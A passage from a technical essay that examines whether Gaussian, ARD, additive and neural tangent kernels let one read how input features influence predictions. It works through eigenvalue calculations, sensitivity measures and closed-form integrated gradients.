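∂ log p(y)/∂ℓⱼ = ½ Σₘₙ (aₘaₙ − [C⁻¹]ₘₙ) K(xₘ, xₙ)(xₘⱼ − xₙⱼ)²/ℓⱼ³,

where the aₘ are the coefficients of the predictor. For an irrelevant feature the gradient pushes ℓⱼ upwards, but the push weakens like 1/ℓⱼ³, so the length scale typically ends up large and finite.

Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, gives an example with 120 observations and two inputs, only the first of which affects the target. The fitted length scales were about 1.7 for the relevant input and 140 for the inert one. With these length scales, a difference of 2 units between two points gives a kernel factor of 0.50 for the relevant input and 0.9999 for the inert one. The fitted function was nearly flat along the inert input.

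This is a success, but the analyst had to judge what counts as large, because ARD ranks inputs without selecting them. Cai recommends adding an artificial input known to be irrelevant and keeping only the inputs whose relevance clearly exceeds that of the artificial one. The marginal likelihood can also have several local maxima, so two people who start the optimizer from different values may get different rankings. Relevant inputs also become harder to distinguish as the number of inputs grows. In another of Cai's simulations, with 150 observations, the estimated relevance of the weakest of three relevant inputs had fallen almost to the level of the irrelevant ones by the time there were 40 inputs.

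### Fast variation is not a large contribution

A more basic problem is that a length scale measures how quickly the function varies along an input, which can differ from how much the input contributes. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, built a test in which eight inputs contribute equally. The target is the sum of eight effects Aⱼ sin(φⱼxⱼ) plus noise with standard deviation 0.3, and each input xⱼ is uniform on (−1, 1). The frequencies φⱼ are evenly spaced from π/10, which gives almost a straight line, to π, which gives a full period. The amplitudes Aⱼ are set so that each effect has variance 1.

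They fitted an ARD model to 300 training points and averaged the relevances 1/ℓⱼ over 200 simulated data sets. The nearly linear inputs had much lower relevances than the nonlinear ones. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, used the same design and found that, with the highest relevance scaled to 1, four of the eight inputs had relevances close to zero. Dropping those four would remove half of the signal's variance.

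We can see why by comparing two effects with variance 1, the line √3x₁ and the sine √2 sin(πx₂), where the inputs are independent and uniform on (−1, 1). If a function of one input is drawn from a GP with a Gaussian kernel, its slope has variance σ_f²/ℓ² and its second derivative has variance 3σ_f²/ℓ⁴. The ratio of the second variance to the first is 3/ℓ², so a shorter length scale ℓ means more bending relative to slope. For the sine, the ratio of the mean square of the second derivative to that of the slope is π², which corresponds to ℓ = √3/π ≈ 0.55. The line does not bend, so its ratio is 0 and the corresponding length scale is infinite.

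This matching is cruder than maximizing the marginal likelihood, and a joint fit to both inputs would give different numbers, but it explains the direction of the error. It also shows that the matching length scale does not depend on amplitude. Reducing a sine's amplitude to one-tenth leaves the ratio and the matching length scale unchanged but reduces the variance to 1% of its original value.

| Measure | Line, √3x₁ | Sine, √2 sin(πx₂) |
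|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance | 50% | 50% |
| Relevance 1/ℓ, by matching | 0 | 1.8 |
| Mean absolute slope | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Mean squared slope | 3.0 | 9.9 |

The last two rows show that a popular remedy, ranking inputs by the mean squared slope of the fitted function, can confuse rapid variation with a large contribution. It scores the sine more than three times as high as the line, although Cai, who suggests the measure, writes that it avoids this confusion. The measure still clearly improves on ARD, which gives the line a score near zero.

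An infinite length scale guarantees that the fitted function ignores an input, but if the length scale is long and finite, a large amplitude can still make the function vary substantially with that input. For example, a GP with ℓ = 100 and σ_f = 100 produces functions that typically have slopes of about 1 and are almost straight over a few units. The relevance also has no sign, so it does not show whether the prediction rises or falls with the input.

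### When amplitude and length scale trade off

The trade-off between amplitude and length scale also makes the estimates less certain. The one-dimensional Laplace kernel with an amplitude, σ_f² exp(−|x − x′|/h), shows this most clearly. The difference between the function's values at two points a short distance d apart has variance close to 2σ_f²d/h. For d = 0.01, the variance is 0.0199 if σ_f² = h = 1 and 0.0200 if σ_f² = h = 4. Sampling more densely within a fixed interval keeps adding information about σ_f²/h, but not enough to determine σ_f² and h separately.

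Zhang proved a general version of this in 2004 for the Matérn kernels, a family that includes the Laplace kernel and has a parameter for smoothness. As *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) states the result, when the inputs have one to three dimensions and the kernel depends only on distance, data from a fixed region can consistently estimate only a certain combination of variance and range. *Asymptotic analysis of maximum likelihood estimation of covariance parameters for Gaussian processes* (2020) notes that parameters that cannot be recovered for this reason have a negligible effect on predictions in the limit. The problem still matters to anyone who reads length scales as relevances, although it can be ignored if only predictions are needed.

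Zhang's theorem does not cover the Gaussian kernel, so the argument that Cai and Paananen and colleagues base on it against ARD does not apply to that kernel. Velandia, Bachoc and colleagues (2016), in *Maximum likelihood estimation for a bivariate Gaussian process under fixed domain asymptotics*, list several kernels for which the individual parameters can be recovered. For the Gaussian kernel, maximum likelihood estimates of the scale parameters are consistent. For a product of one-dimensional Laplace kernels, all the parameters can be recovered when there is more than one input.

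However, consistency assumes unlimited data from the assumed model, and the trade-off can still be severe with a few hundred observations. If an effect is nearly linear, doubling both σ_f and ℓ leaves the typical slope unchanged, and little else in the data distinguishes the two settings. Paananen and colleagues measured the instability by refitting models on 50 random splits of each data set. On the Boston housing data, their two measures ranked the same variable first in most splits, while ARD ranked three other variables first about equally often.

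### Measuring the effect on predictions

These two measures use the fitted predictions rather than the length scales. The first, KL, shifts one input of a training point by a tiny amount Δ and measures how much the predictive distribution changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. The score is √(2D)/Δ, averaged over the training points. With Gaussian noise and a constant predictive variance, it tends to the absolute slope of the predictive mean divided by the predictive standard deviation, so a steep slope counts for less where the model is uncertain.

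The second measure, VAR, uses larger changes in an input than a tiny step. It varies the input over its likely values given the other inputs, computes the variance of the predictive mean, and averages this variance over the training points. It finds the likely values by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the inputs.

When the eight equal effects had uniform inputs, both measures still gave the nonlinear ones higher relevance, though by a smaller margin than ARD did. When Paananen and colleagues drew the inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.4 and rescaled the effects to variance 1, both measures gave all eight almost equal relevance. The KL measure differs between the two cases in large part because the sine's mean absolute slope is 1.63 times the line's with the uniform inputs but only 1.19 times with the normal ones. For VAR, part of the explanation may be that a Gaussian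 fitted to uniform inputs puts about 8% of its probability outside their range, where the model must extrapolate.

They also compared the rankings on five real data sets with between 7 and 102 inputs, by refitting the model with only the top-ranked inputs. Their rankings led to better predictions on test data than ARD's, especially when the model used only the first few inputs. They advise against reading a length scale as predictive relevance, but still favor the ARD kernel because separate length scales often improve the fit.

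Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari (2019), in *Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences*, replaced the small step of KL with exact derivatives and extended the approach to interactions between pairs of inputs. They show that in linear regression, an input whose estimated coefficient is exactly zero still gets a positive score if moving it changes the uncertainty of the prediction. With unlimited data, the contribution from uncertainty vanishes and the score becomes proportional to the size of the coefficient. With few data, a high score may therefore reflect uncertainty about the input's effect.

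The projection method of Piironen and Vehtari measures an input's relevance by how well the model can do without it. It first fits a GP to all the inputs. For a smaller set of inputs, it then looks for the GP whose predictions are as close as possible to the full model's. The remaining discrepancy measures how much is lost by leaving out the other inputs. In their simulation, removing any one of the eight inputs produced the same discrepancy on average, which is the right answer. The method is slow because it fits a new model for every set it tries. Searching for good sets took about 40 minutes on the Boston housing data, with 13 inputs, and 15 hours on crime data with 102. ARD's ranking requires no extra computation once the model is fitted.

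These methods help with the Gaussian kernel because they do not rely on reading a length scale for each feature from its parameters. The slope-based scores need derivatives of the predictions, VAR needs only the predictions, and projection needs a model that we can refit on fewer inputs.

### Kernels that split the function into parts

Another reply changes the kernel so that there is more to read. If K is a sum of kernels that each look at only a few features, the predictor splits in the same way. For K = Σᵤ Kᵤ, where u runs over sets of features,

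f(x) = Σᵤ fᵤ(x), with fᵤ(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ Kᵤ(x, xᵢ).

All the parts share the same coefficients aᵢ. A part with one feature is a main effect, which we can plot as a curve, and a part with two is an interaction, which we can plot as a surface. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (2011) introduced a kernel that includes every order of interaction, from single features up to all of them together. Each order has its own variance, which shows how much that order matters.

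The parts of such a sum are not unique. We can add a constant to one main effect and subtract it from another without changing f, and an interaction can absorb a whole main effect. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022) showed this in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* with data from x₁² − 2x₂ + cos(3x₁)sin(5x₂). Nine runs of the unconstrained model ended at three different solutions. In one solution they plotted, the interaction had absorbed much of the quadratic and linear effects.

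Their remedy, which builds on earlier work by Durrande and colleagues, is to require every part to average to zero over each of its features. For a one-feature kernel k, this means replacing it with

k̃(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − m(x)m(x′)/M,

where m(x) is the average of k(x, ·) over the distribution of the feature, and M is the average of m. Products of these modified kernels give the interactions. The result is the functional ANOVA decomposition, in which the parts are uncorrelated if the features are independent. The variance of f is then the sum of the variances of the parts, known as Sobol indices. All nine runs of the modified model found the same solution.

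This decomposition handles the line and the sine correctly. A well-fitted model recovers one straight and one wavy curve, each with half of the variance. It also separates the product x₁x₂ from the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, which had the same attributions at (1, 1). For independent inputs uniform on (0, 1),

x₁x₂ = ¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½),

so each main effect has 3/7 of the variance and the interaction has 1/7. The average has no interaction.

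Restricting the model to simple parts can reduce accuracy surprisingly little. On pumadyn, a benchmark with eight inputs, the unconstrained additive model needed an interaction of all eight. Lu and colleagues matched its accuracy with two main effects and one interaction, which explained over 99% of the variance of the fitted function. They also trained a model on SUSY, a physics data set of five million simulated particle collisions, where ten curves and surfaces explained 96% of the variance. The model's area under the curve, a measure of how well it separates the two classes, was 0.865, compared with 0.852 for a GP with an ordinary Gaussian kernel and 0.867 for the best neural network in the comparison.

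Real features are rarely independent, and when they are dependent, the variances of the parts generally don't add up to the total variance. The number of parts is another limit, because it grows exponentially with the number of features if we allow every interaction. Ten features give 1,023 possible parts, of which only 55 are main effects or pairwise interactions. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025) point out this growth in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* and compute exact Shapley values to summarize the parts.

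For this reason, Wiecha, Harrington and colleagues (2026) go no further than pairs of inputs in *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes*. They add that a high importance score is not evidence that an input is associated with the outcome. To test for an association, they multiply all the kernel terms involving the input by a parameter δ and test whether δ = 0. They found an association between obesity and inorganic arsenic in private wells in data from 1,693 census tracts in North Carolina. A significant result does not show the direction or shape of the effect, so they plot the significant effects with a separate additive model.

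### Which classical kernels satisfy the premise

The table leaves out two of the five questions about influence, those on training examples and learned features, because their answers do not differ between these kernels. "No" means we cannot read the answer from the model's parameters or plots, although we may still be able to compute it.

| Kernel | Which inputs can the kernel use? | How sensitive is the function? | How does a prediction divide? |
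|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All, on equal terms | Yes, from the weights | Yes |
| Polynomial of low degree, few inputs | All, on equal terms | Yes, from the monomials | Yes, except for products |
| Gaussian, one length scale | All, on equal terms | No | No |
| Gaussian with ARD | All, each on its own scale | No | No |
| Additive, main effects only | All, one at a time | Yes, from the curves | Yes |
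| Additive, with pairs | All, singly and in pairs | Yes, from curves and surfaces | Yes, except for interactions |

The premise therefore holds for linear, low-order additive and small polynomial kernels, but not for the Gaussian kernel that Huang compared with the NTK. ARD would have helped with that kernel, but mainly by showing which inputs it can use. Butler and colleagues go too far when they call kernel machines with ARD inherently interpretable.

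The premise fails even for the Gaussian kernel, whose product form is the one advantage over the NTK that Huang could point to. That form separates the features within a single similarity, but a prediction is a weighted sum of many such products, one for each training example. A sum of products does not generally split into one term per feature. When it does not, the effect of a price change on the prediction also depends on size and colour.

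## What the formula of the neural tangent kernel shows about input features

The second premise of the case against the NTK is that we can't tell from its formula how each input feature influences the predictions. We can check this for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer below, because their formula is short.

### Two lengths and an angle

Without biases, the NTK of a ReLU network is the product of the two inputs' lengths and a function of u, the cosine of the angle between them. Yang and Salman (2019) observe in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that the kernel still depends only on the lengths and the angle when the network has biases. The same is true of the NNGP kernel.

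Rotating all the inputs together leaves the kernel unchanged because of how the starting weights are drawn. A hidden unit in the first layer receives x only through w·x, and the coordinates of w are independent normal variables with the same variance, so w is equally likely to point in any direction. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) defines a kernel as rotation-invariant if it depends only on ‖x‖, ‖x′‖ and x·x′. Its examples include the Gaussian and Laplace kernels as well as the NNGP kernel and the NTK of fully connected networks.

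The NTK therefore resembles a Gaussian kernel with one length scale. It can use all the inputs equally, and it has no parameter specific to any one of them. Rotation invariance also means that the kernel can treat separate effects and interactions alike. For example, rotating the inputs by 45° turns x₁² − x₂², a sum of two separate effects, into 2x₁x₂, a pure interaction, so a rotation-invariant kernel learns both equally easily if the data are spread evenly in all directions.

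The NTK still differs from the Gaussian kernel in ways that matter for explanation. It does not factor into a product over features, as the Gaussian kernel and a few others do. Many classical kernels also lack this property, including the Laplace kernel, because the square root in its distance mixes the features.

The NTK without biases also depends on the zero point of each feature. Suppose we describe two days by temperature in degrees Celsius and wind speed, as (10, 5) and (30, 5). The angle between these vectors is 17°. If we record temperature in kelvins instead, the angle falls to 0.07°, which is too small to affect the kernel much. The Gaussian kernel depends only on the difference between inputs, so this change would not affect it. Anyone who explains an NTK model should therefore report how they centred the inputs as well as how they scaled them.

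In one respect, the simplest NTK is easier to read than the Gaussian kernel. Since k₀(u) + k₀(−u) = 1, the formula for one hidden layer without biases gives

NTK(u) − NTK(−u) = 2u.

Half the difference between the predictions at x and −x is therefore linear in x:

½[f(x) − f(−x)] = w·x, with w = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ.

If each feature has mean zero, −x is the mirror image of x around the average, and w gives each feature's effect on the contrast between x and −x. In the two-point example without a penalty, the weights are 0.51 and −0.08. The rest of the function takes the same value at x and −x and has no formula as short. The function splits into a linear part and a symmetric part because the ReLU does, with max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. This split disappears once the network has biases or more hidden layers.

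### A close relative of the Laplace kernel

*On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman et al., 2020) compares the NTK of ReLU networks with the much older Laplace kernel. Its main theorem concerns the kernels' function spaces, meaning the sets of functions with finite norm ‖f‖, for inputs of unit length and networks whose biases start at zero. With one hidden layer, the two kernels have the same function space. For deeper networks, the paper proves that the NTK's space contains the Laplace kernel's. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) proves the reverse inclusion, so the spaces are equal at every depth.

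The proof uses eigenfunctions. A function g is an eigenfunction of a kernel if averaging K(x, x′)g(x′) over the data points x′ gives g(x) times a constant, the eigenvalue. Kernel regression learns eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues faster. When the data are uniform on the sphere, all rotation-invariant kernels have the same eigenfunctions and differ only in their eigenvalues. These eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine and cosine waves. Geifman and colleagues showed that, with d inputs, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel and of the NTK with one hidden layer both shrink like k⁻ᵈ as the frequency k grows. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues shrink exponentially, so its function space contains only very smooth functions.

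The NTK and the Laplace kernel can make different predictions even though they have the same function space, because their eigenvalues shrink at the same rate but are not equal. The kernels also differ when inputs vary in length, so Geifman and colleagues tested a modified Laplace kernel that grows with input length as the NTK does. On 90 small data sets, its average accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 82.0% for the NTK, 81.1% for the ordinary Laplace kernel and 81.0% for the Gaussian. The modified Laplace kernel and the NTK also had similar accuracies on the individual data sets, and on the SUSY particle-collision data, both had an area under the curve of 0.877.

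These experiments do not show that attributions would agree, because two equally accurate models can divide a prediction differently among the inputs. But they make it hard to accept the Laplace kernel as interpretable while rejecting the NTK for its formula. Geifman and colleagues suggest that the similarity may make deep networks easier to interpret, because the Laplace kernel has a simple closed form. That seems too hopeful for input features, since the kernel's only parameter is its width, which gives no information about any particular feature.

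### A separate scale for each input

We can add the missing parameters by replacing K(x, x′) with K(Dx, Dx′), where D is a diagonal matrix with an entry sⱼ ≥ 0 for each feature j. This multiplies feature j by sⱼ before the first layer of the network. The result is still a valid kernel because it is the old kernel evaluated at transformed inputs. The same change turns a Gaussian kernel with length scale 1 into the ARD kernel with length scales ℓⱼ = 1/sⱼ.

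The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) agree in the first feature and differ in the second. With equal scales they are perpendicular, and the NTK with one hidden layer gives them a correlation, K(x, x′)/√(K(x, x)K(x′, x′)), of 0.16. Halving the second scale, s₂, raises the correlation to 0.55. At s₂ = 0 the correlation is 1, and the second feature can no longer affect any prediction.

This device was used in neural networks before it was used in kernels. Cai traces the idea and the name to David MacKay's work on Bayesian neural networks in the early 1990s. MacKay gave the weights leaving each input their own prior variance and estimated it from the data, so that the weights of an irrelevant input would shrink towards zero. A model of this kind won a 1993 competition to predict energy use that had about 150 entrants. Radford Neal used the same priors but sampled the variances instead of optimizing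 them. He also proved that a Bayesian network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. In that limit, the variances for each input become parameters of a kernel, and in 1996 Williams and Rasmussen fitted Gaussian processes with a separate length scale for every input. Butler and colleagues count some kernel machines as interpretable because of such parameters.

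For the NNGP kernel, MacKay's variances and the matrix D have the same effect, because multiplying xⱼ by a zero-mean normal weight with standard deviation sⱼ gives the same distribution as multiplying sⱼxⱼ by a standard normal weight. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) write out this kernel and give the condition for fitting its scales to data in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*. Huang's error-function kernel has relevance parameters of the same type.

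Changing the initial variances of a feature's weights is not enough to remove the feature from the NTK. The factor x·x′ in the kernel comes from the derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden weights. If all the weights on feature j start at exactly zero, the untrained network's output doesn't depend on the feature, but training can still move the weights away from zero, and the kernel still contains the product xⱼx′ⱼ. To remove the feature, we have to rescale the input itself by sⱼ, or equivalently multiply the initial standard deviation of its weights by sⱼ and their learning rate by sⱼ².

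A modeller can then fit the scales using the marginal likelihood, as with a Gaussian kernel. For a network without biases, doubling every scale only multiplies the kernel by four, so the overall size of the scales acts as an amplitude and only their ratios distinguish the features. Fitted scales should be interpreted as cautiously as ARD length scales, which can be a poor guide to how much an input contributes. Still, a modeller who accepts ARD as a way to make the Gaussian kernel interpretable has no reason to reject it for the NTK.

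### Three inputs worked out in full

With inputs that take only two values, we can go much further and write down the whole fitted function. Suppose there are three yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1, which gives eight possible inputs. We divide them by √3 so that they have unit length, and use the NTK with one hidden layer and no biases. The cosine then depends only on how many features agree:

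| Features that agree | u | NTK(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.706 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 0.039 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first disagreement multiplies the similarity by 0.35 and the second by 0.06. A Gaussian kernel with length scale 1, applied to the original values of ±1, would multiply it by 0.135 each time, because that kernel is a product of one factor per feature.

Yang and Salman proved that on such data the eigenfunctions are the products of inputs: the constant 1, the single inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, the pairs x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃, and the triple x₁x₂x₃. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) uses the same eigenfunctions. The products are eigenfunctions because the kernel depends only on which features agree. It is therefore a function of z, where zᵢ = xᵢx′ᵢ is 1 if feature i agrees and −1 if it does not. Since xᵢ² = 1, we can write x′ᵢ = xᵢzᵢ. Averaging K(x, x′)x′₁x′₂ over x′ then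 gives x₁x₂ times the average of K·z₁z₂ over z, which is a constant, so x₁x₂ is an eigenfunction. The same argument works for any other product.

That number is the eigenvalue. For a single input such as x₁, we add up the kernel over the eight points, with a plus sign where x₁ agrees and a minus sign where it does not. One point agrees in all three features. Of the three that agree in two, two agree in x₁ and one does not, which leaves one plus sign. Of the three that agree in one, one agrees in x₁ and two do not, which leaves one minus sign. The eigenvalue is

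(2 + 0.706 − 0.039 − 0)/8 = 0.333.

The other eigenvalues follow in the same way. The table also gives them for three other kernels:

| Kernel | Constant | Single inputs | Pairs | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK, one hidden layer, no biases | 0.529 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0 |
| NTK, one hidden layer with biases | 1.029 | 0.485 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| NTK, two hidden layers, no biases | 0.981 | 0.417 | 0.226 | 0.090 |
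| Gaussian, length scale 1 | 0.183 | 0.139 | 0.106 | 0.081 |

The zero in the first row is exact, because a product of three inputs changes sign when x becomes −x, and the only part of this model's function that does so is linear. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) proves the corresponding result on the sphere, where the eigenvalues are zero for all odd degrees from three up. The table shows that the value is no longer zero when the model has biases or a second hidden layer.

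Now let the target be

y = x₁ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃,

and fit the first kernel to all eight points with a penalty of 1. Kernel ridge regression multiplies the coefficient of each product by 8μ/(8μ + 1), where μ is the eigenvalue and 8 is the number of training points. The fitted function is

f(x) = 0.727x₁ + 0.557x₂x₃.

We can read the influence of every input from this formula. The first input has a separate effect, so changing x₁ from 1 to −1 always lowers the prediction by 1.45. The other two inputs matter only through their interaction. We compute Shapley values by averaging over the eight points to remove inputs, which divides each product equally among the inputs in it. The next table compares the attributions at (1, 1, 1) with those of the target and of two other models fitted with the same penalty.

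| Function | Coefficients of x₁, x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ | Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1, 1, 1 | 1.333, 0.833, 0.833 |
| NTK, one hidden layer, no biases | 0.727, 0.557, 0 | 0.727, 0.278, 0.278 |
| NTK, two hidden layers, no biases | 0.769, 0.644, 0.420 | 0.909, 0.462, 0.462 |
| Gaussian, length scale 1 | 0.527, 0.459, 0.393 | 0.658, 0.360, 0.360 |

The attributions for the first NTK are exact, but they describe a model that leaves out the triple. In the model, x₁ gets 2.6 times the credit of x₂, compared with 1.6 times in the target. More data or a smaller penalty would not help. As the penalty goes to zero, the fitted function tends to x₁ + x₂x₃, which is wrong by exactly 1 at every training point. This failure is obvious from the training errors but not from the attributions alone.

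The method does not require all eight points. On ±1 inputs, the kernel is a weighted sum of the products, with the eigenvalues as weights. For any training set, the coefficient of the product over a set S of features is therefore

c_S = μ_S Σᵢ aᵢ ∏ⱼ∈S xᵢⱼ,

where μ_S is the eigenvalue, which depends only on the size of S, and xᵢⱼ is feature j of training example i. This is the same kind of decomposition that Lu and colleagues built into their additive kernels. The NTK has it on binary data without any change to the kernel. If the inputs are not independent and evenly split between +1 and −1, the formula still holds, but the variances of the parts no longer have to add up.

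### What gets harder with real data

Most data are not binary, and with continuous inputs the eigenfunctions depend on the data distribution. They are known exactly only in very symmetric cases. For example, they are spherical harmonics when the training data are uniform on the sphere (*Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, 2020).

Karkada and colleagues approximate a kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues for less tidy data. Each approximate eigenfunction is a product of polynomials, each in one of the data's principal directions, the uncorrelated combinations of inputs that principal component analysis finds. Its eigenvalue is a constant that depends on the product's total degree, multiplied by the variance along each direction raised to the product's degree in that direction. They proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and found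 that it worked well for several rotation-invariant kernels on real image data sets.

In this approximation, the model learns along principal directions, which usually mix many inputs. Suppose two standardized inputs have a correlation of 0.9. Their principal directions are (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with variance 1.9, and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with variance 0.1. The eigenvalue for the linear function of the sum is 19 times as large as that for the difference. If the target depends only on x₁, a model with little data will mostly learn the sum and spread the influence over both inputs. An attribution that gives x₂ substantial credit would then describe the model correctly, even though the target does not depend on x₂. The Gaussian kernel with one length scale has the same problem.

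The number of products also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does for additive kernels. Each coefficient still takes only one sum over the training examples, so an analyst can compute the coefficients for all single inputs and pairs. The amount of data is a tighter limit than computing power. Yang and Salman note that 576 inputs give about 5 × 10¹¹ products of five, while ImageNet, one of the largest public data sets at the time, had roughly 15 million images.

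Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied targets that depend on only a few directions of the input in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*. If the data vary about equally in all directions, a rotation-invariant kernel cannot give the relevant directions more weight. In the extreme case where the target is a single hidden unit, a network with one hidden unit can learn it from about d log d examples, where d is the input dimension. The error of the kernel methods stays above a fixed level for any number of examples that grows polynomially with d.

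Kernel methods do better when the data vary most in the directions that matter for the target. In the model of Ghorbani and colleagues, d₀ of the d input directions carry the signal and have r² times the variance of the others. The effective dimension is the larger of d₀ and d/r², and a smooth kernel needs on the order of its square in examples to learn the quadratic part of a target. With 1,000 input features, 10 signal directions and r² = 25, the effective dimension is 40, so the kernel needs roughly 1,600 examples, compared with a million if all directions had equal variance. When Ghorbani and colleagues added high-frequency noise to images of clothing, which evened out the variation across directions, the accuracy of the kernel methods fell much faster than that of a network with one hidden layer. A faithful explanation of an NTK model may therefore describe a model that failed to find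 the relevant inputs.

In the lazy regime, a model that fits noisy data exactly can be the sum of a low-degree polynomial that is useful for prediction and a complicated remainder that fits the noise with little harm to accuracy (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021, *Deep learning*). The remainder may still affect the model's slopes, so a sensitivity measured close to a training example could partly reflect the noise in that example's target.

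Depth changes the eigenvalues without adding any parameter for individual features. In calculations with 128 binary inputs, Yang and Salman found that the weight on products of many inputs rose as networks got deeper, up to an optimal depth, and then fell. As St-Arnaud and colleagues discuss, in the limit of infinite depth the NTK predictor no longer depends on the data at new inputs, so there is no feature influence to explain. They show that the predictor stays informative if depth and training time grow at suitable rates with the size of the data set.

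Convolutional networks break the rotation invariance because they process small patches of neighbouring pixels, which can make the formula more informative. A simple example is a kernel that applies a fully connected NTK to each patch of ±1 inputs and averages the results. *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation* (2023) shows that for convolutional kernels on such data, the eigenfunctions are again products of inputs. A product whose inputs do not fit into a single patch has an eigenvalue of zero, since no term of the average contains it. We can therefore tell from the kernel alone that the model will not use interactions between distant pixels. No result this simple is available for several convolutional layers and real images. Geifman and colleagues left the analysis of convolutional networks to future work, but they built a classical counterpart by applying Laplace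 or Gaussian kernels repeatedly to image patches. On CIFAR-10, these kernels reached 65.2% and 66.8% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for the convolutional NTK.

### One kernel per layer

Alemohammad and colleagues looked for interpretability in the layers instead, with their learned weights for each class and layer. Every hidden layer in their NFT-K design has its own output, and the prediction for a class is the weighted sum of these outputs. In the infinite-width limit with fixed weights, this gives kernel ridge regression with the kernel

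K_c(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ ω_ℓc K_ℓ(x, x′),

where K_ℓ is the NTK of a network with ℓ hidden layers and ω_ℓc ≥ 0 is the weight of layer ℓ for class c.

They tested this on finite networks, with 256 units per layer for the MNIST digits and 128 for film reviews labelled positive or negative. On MNIST, the ten-layer version was about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network of the same depth, but the twenty-layer version was two points less accurate (95.23% against 97.22%). On the reviews, the two designs differed by at most 0.4 points. About half the weights were zero in every case, and on the reviews some layers contributed nothing. In the ten-layer digit model, the weights for 4 and 9 were nearly the same, except that layer 7 contributed to the 4 but not to the 9.

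These weights give no information about individual pixels, because every K_ℓ, and so any weighted sum of them, depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Changing the weights alters how fast the similarity falls as the angle grows, but it affects all pixels alike. The layer weights may not be very stable, because the NTKs of neighbouring depths are similar functions of the angle and can partly replace one another. Alemohammad and colleagues do not report whether a different random start would produce the same zeros. A diagonal matrix D in front of the first layer, with one parameter for each pixel, would have been a more direct way to learn about the inputs.

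## Attributing single predictions to input features in kernel and Gaussian-process models

The third premise of the case against the NTK is that, without parameters to inspect, explaining the influence of input features is impossible or at least harder. Attribution methods do not need such parameters, so explanation is possible, and we only need to test whether it is harder.

### The slope of a kernel predictor

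The slope of a kernel predictor is a weighted sum of the slopes of the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel with a length scale ℓⱼ for each feature,

∂f(x)/∂xⱼ = −Σₙ aₙ K(x, xₙ)(xⱼ − xₙⱼ)/ℓⱼ².

A training example with a positive coefficient raises the prediction as x moves towards it, and one with a negative coefficient lowers it. In the two-point example with a penalty of 0.1, the slope in the first coordinate at x = (0.8, 0.6) is 0.35. Moving towards x₁ contributes 0.17 of this, and moving away from x₂ contributes 0.18.

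If f is a Gaussian process with a kernel smooth enough for its derivative to exist, its slope is also Gaussian, because a derivative is a limit of differences and differences of jointly Gaussian variables are Gaussian. In the example, the slopes are 0.35 ± 0.79 and −0.59 ± 0.77 (one standard deviation). The two training points determine the predicted slopes exactly but leave the slopes of the unknown function very uncertain.

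### Integrated gradients in closed form

Integrated gradients adds up these slopes along the straight line from a baseline x̃ to x. Butler and colleagues found an exact formula for this integral for the Gaussian kernel with ARD.

Write δⱼ = xⱼ − x̃ⱼ for the change in feature j, and ρⱼ = x̃ⱼ − xₙⱼ for the gap between the baseline and training example n. On the line, the similarity to example n is σ_f²E(t), with

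E(t) = exp(−½(Pt² + 2Qt + R)), P = Σⱼ δⱼ²/ℓⱼ², Q = Σⱼ δⱼρⱼ/ℓⱼ², R = Σⱼ ρⱼ²/ℓⱼ².

This is a Gaussian bump in the single variable t. The slope in feature i multiplies the bump by a linear function of t, so two integrals are enough:

I₀ = ∫₀¹ E(t) dt = √(π/(2P)) · exp(Q²/(2P) − R/2) · [erf((P + Q)/√(2P)) − erf(Q/√(2P))],

I₁ = ∫₀¹ t E(t) dt = (E(0) − E(1) − Q I₀)/P,

where erf is the error function, which any statistics library can compute. The share of feature i is then

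Σₙ aₙAₙᵢ, with Aₙᵢ = −σ_f² δᵢ(δᵢI₁ + ρᵢI₀)/ℓᵢ².

The formula requires computing one such term for each training example and feature. With the baseline (0, 0), it gives 0.37 + 0.08 = 0.44 for the first coordinate, after rounding, and −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25 for the second. In each sum, the first number comes from x₁ and the second from x₂.

The shares from integrated gradients can correct the main error of ARD. Suppose a model has learned the sum of the line √3x₁ and the sine √2 sin(πx₂). The length scale that matches the line is infinite, so ARD gives x₁ zero relevance. At (0.5, 0.5), integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives x₁ a share of 0.87 and x₂ a share of 1.41, which are the contributions of the line and the sine to the prediction.

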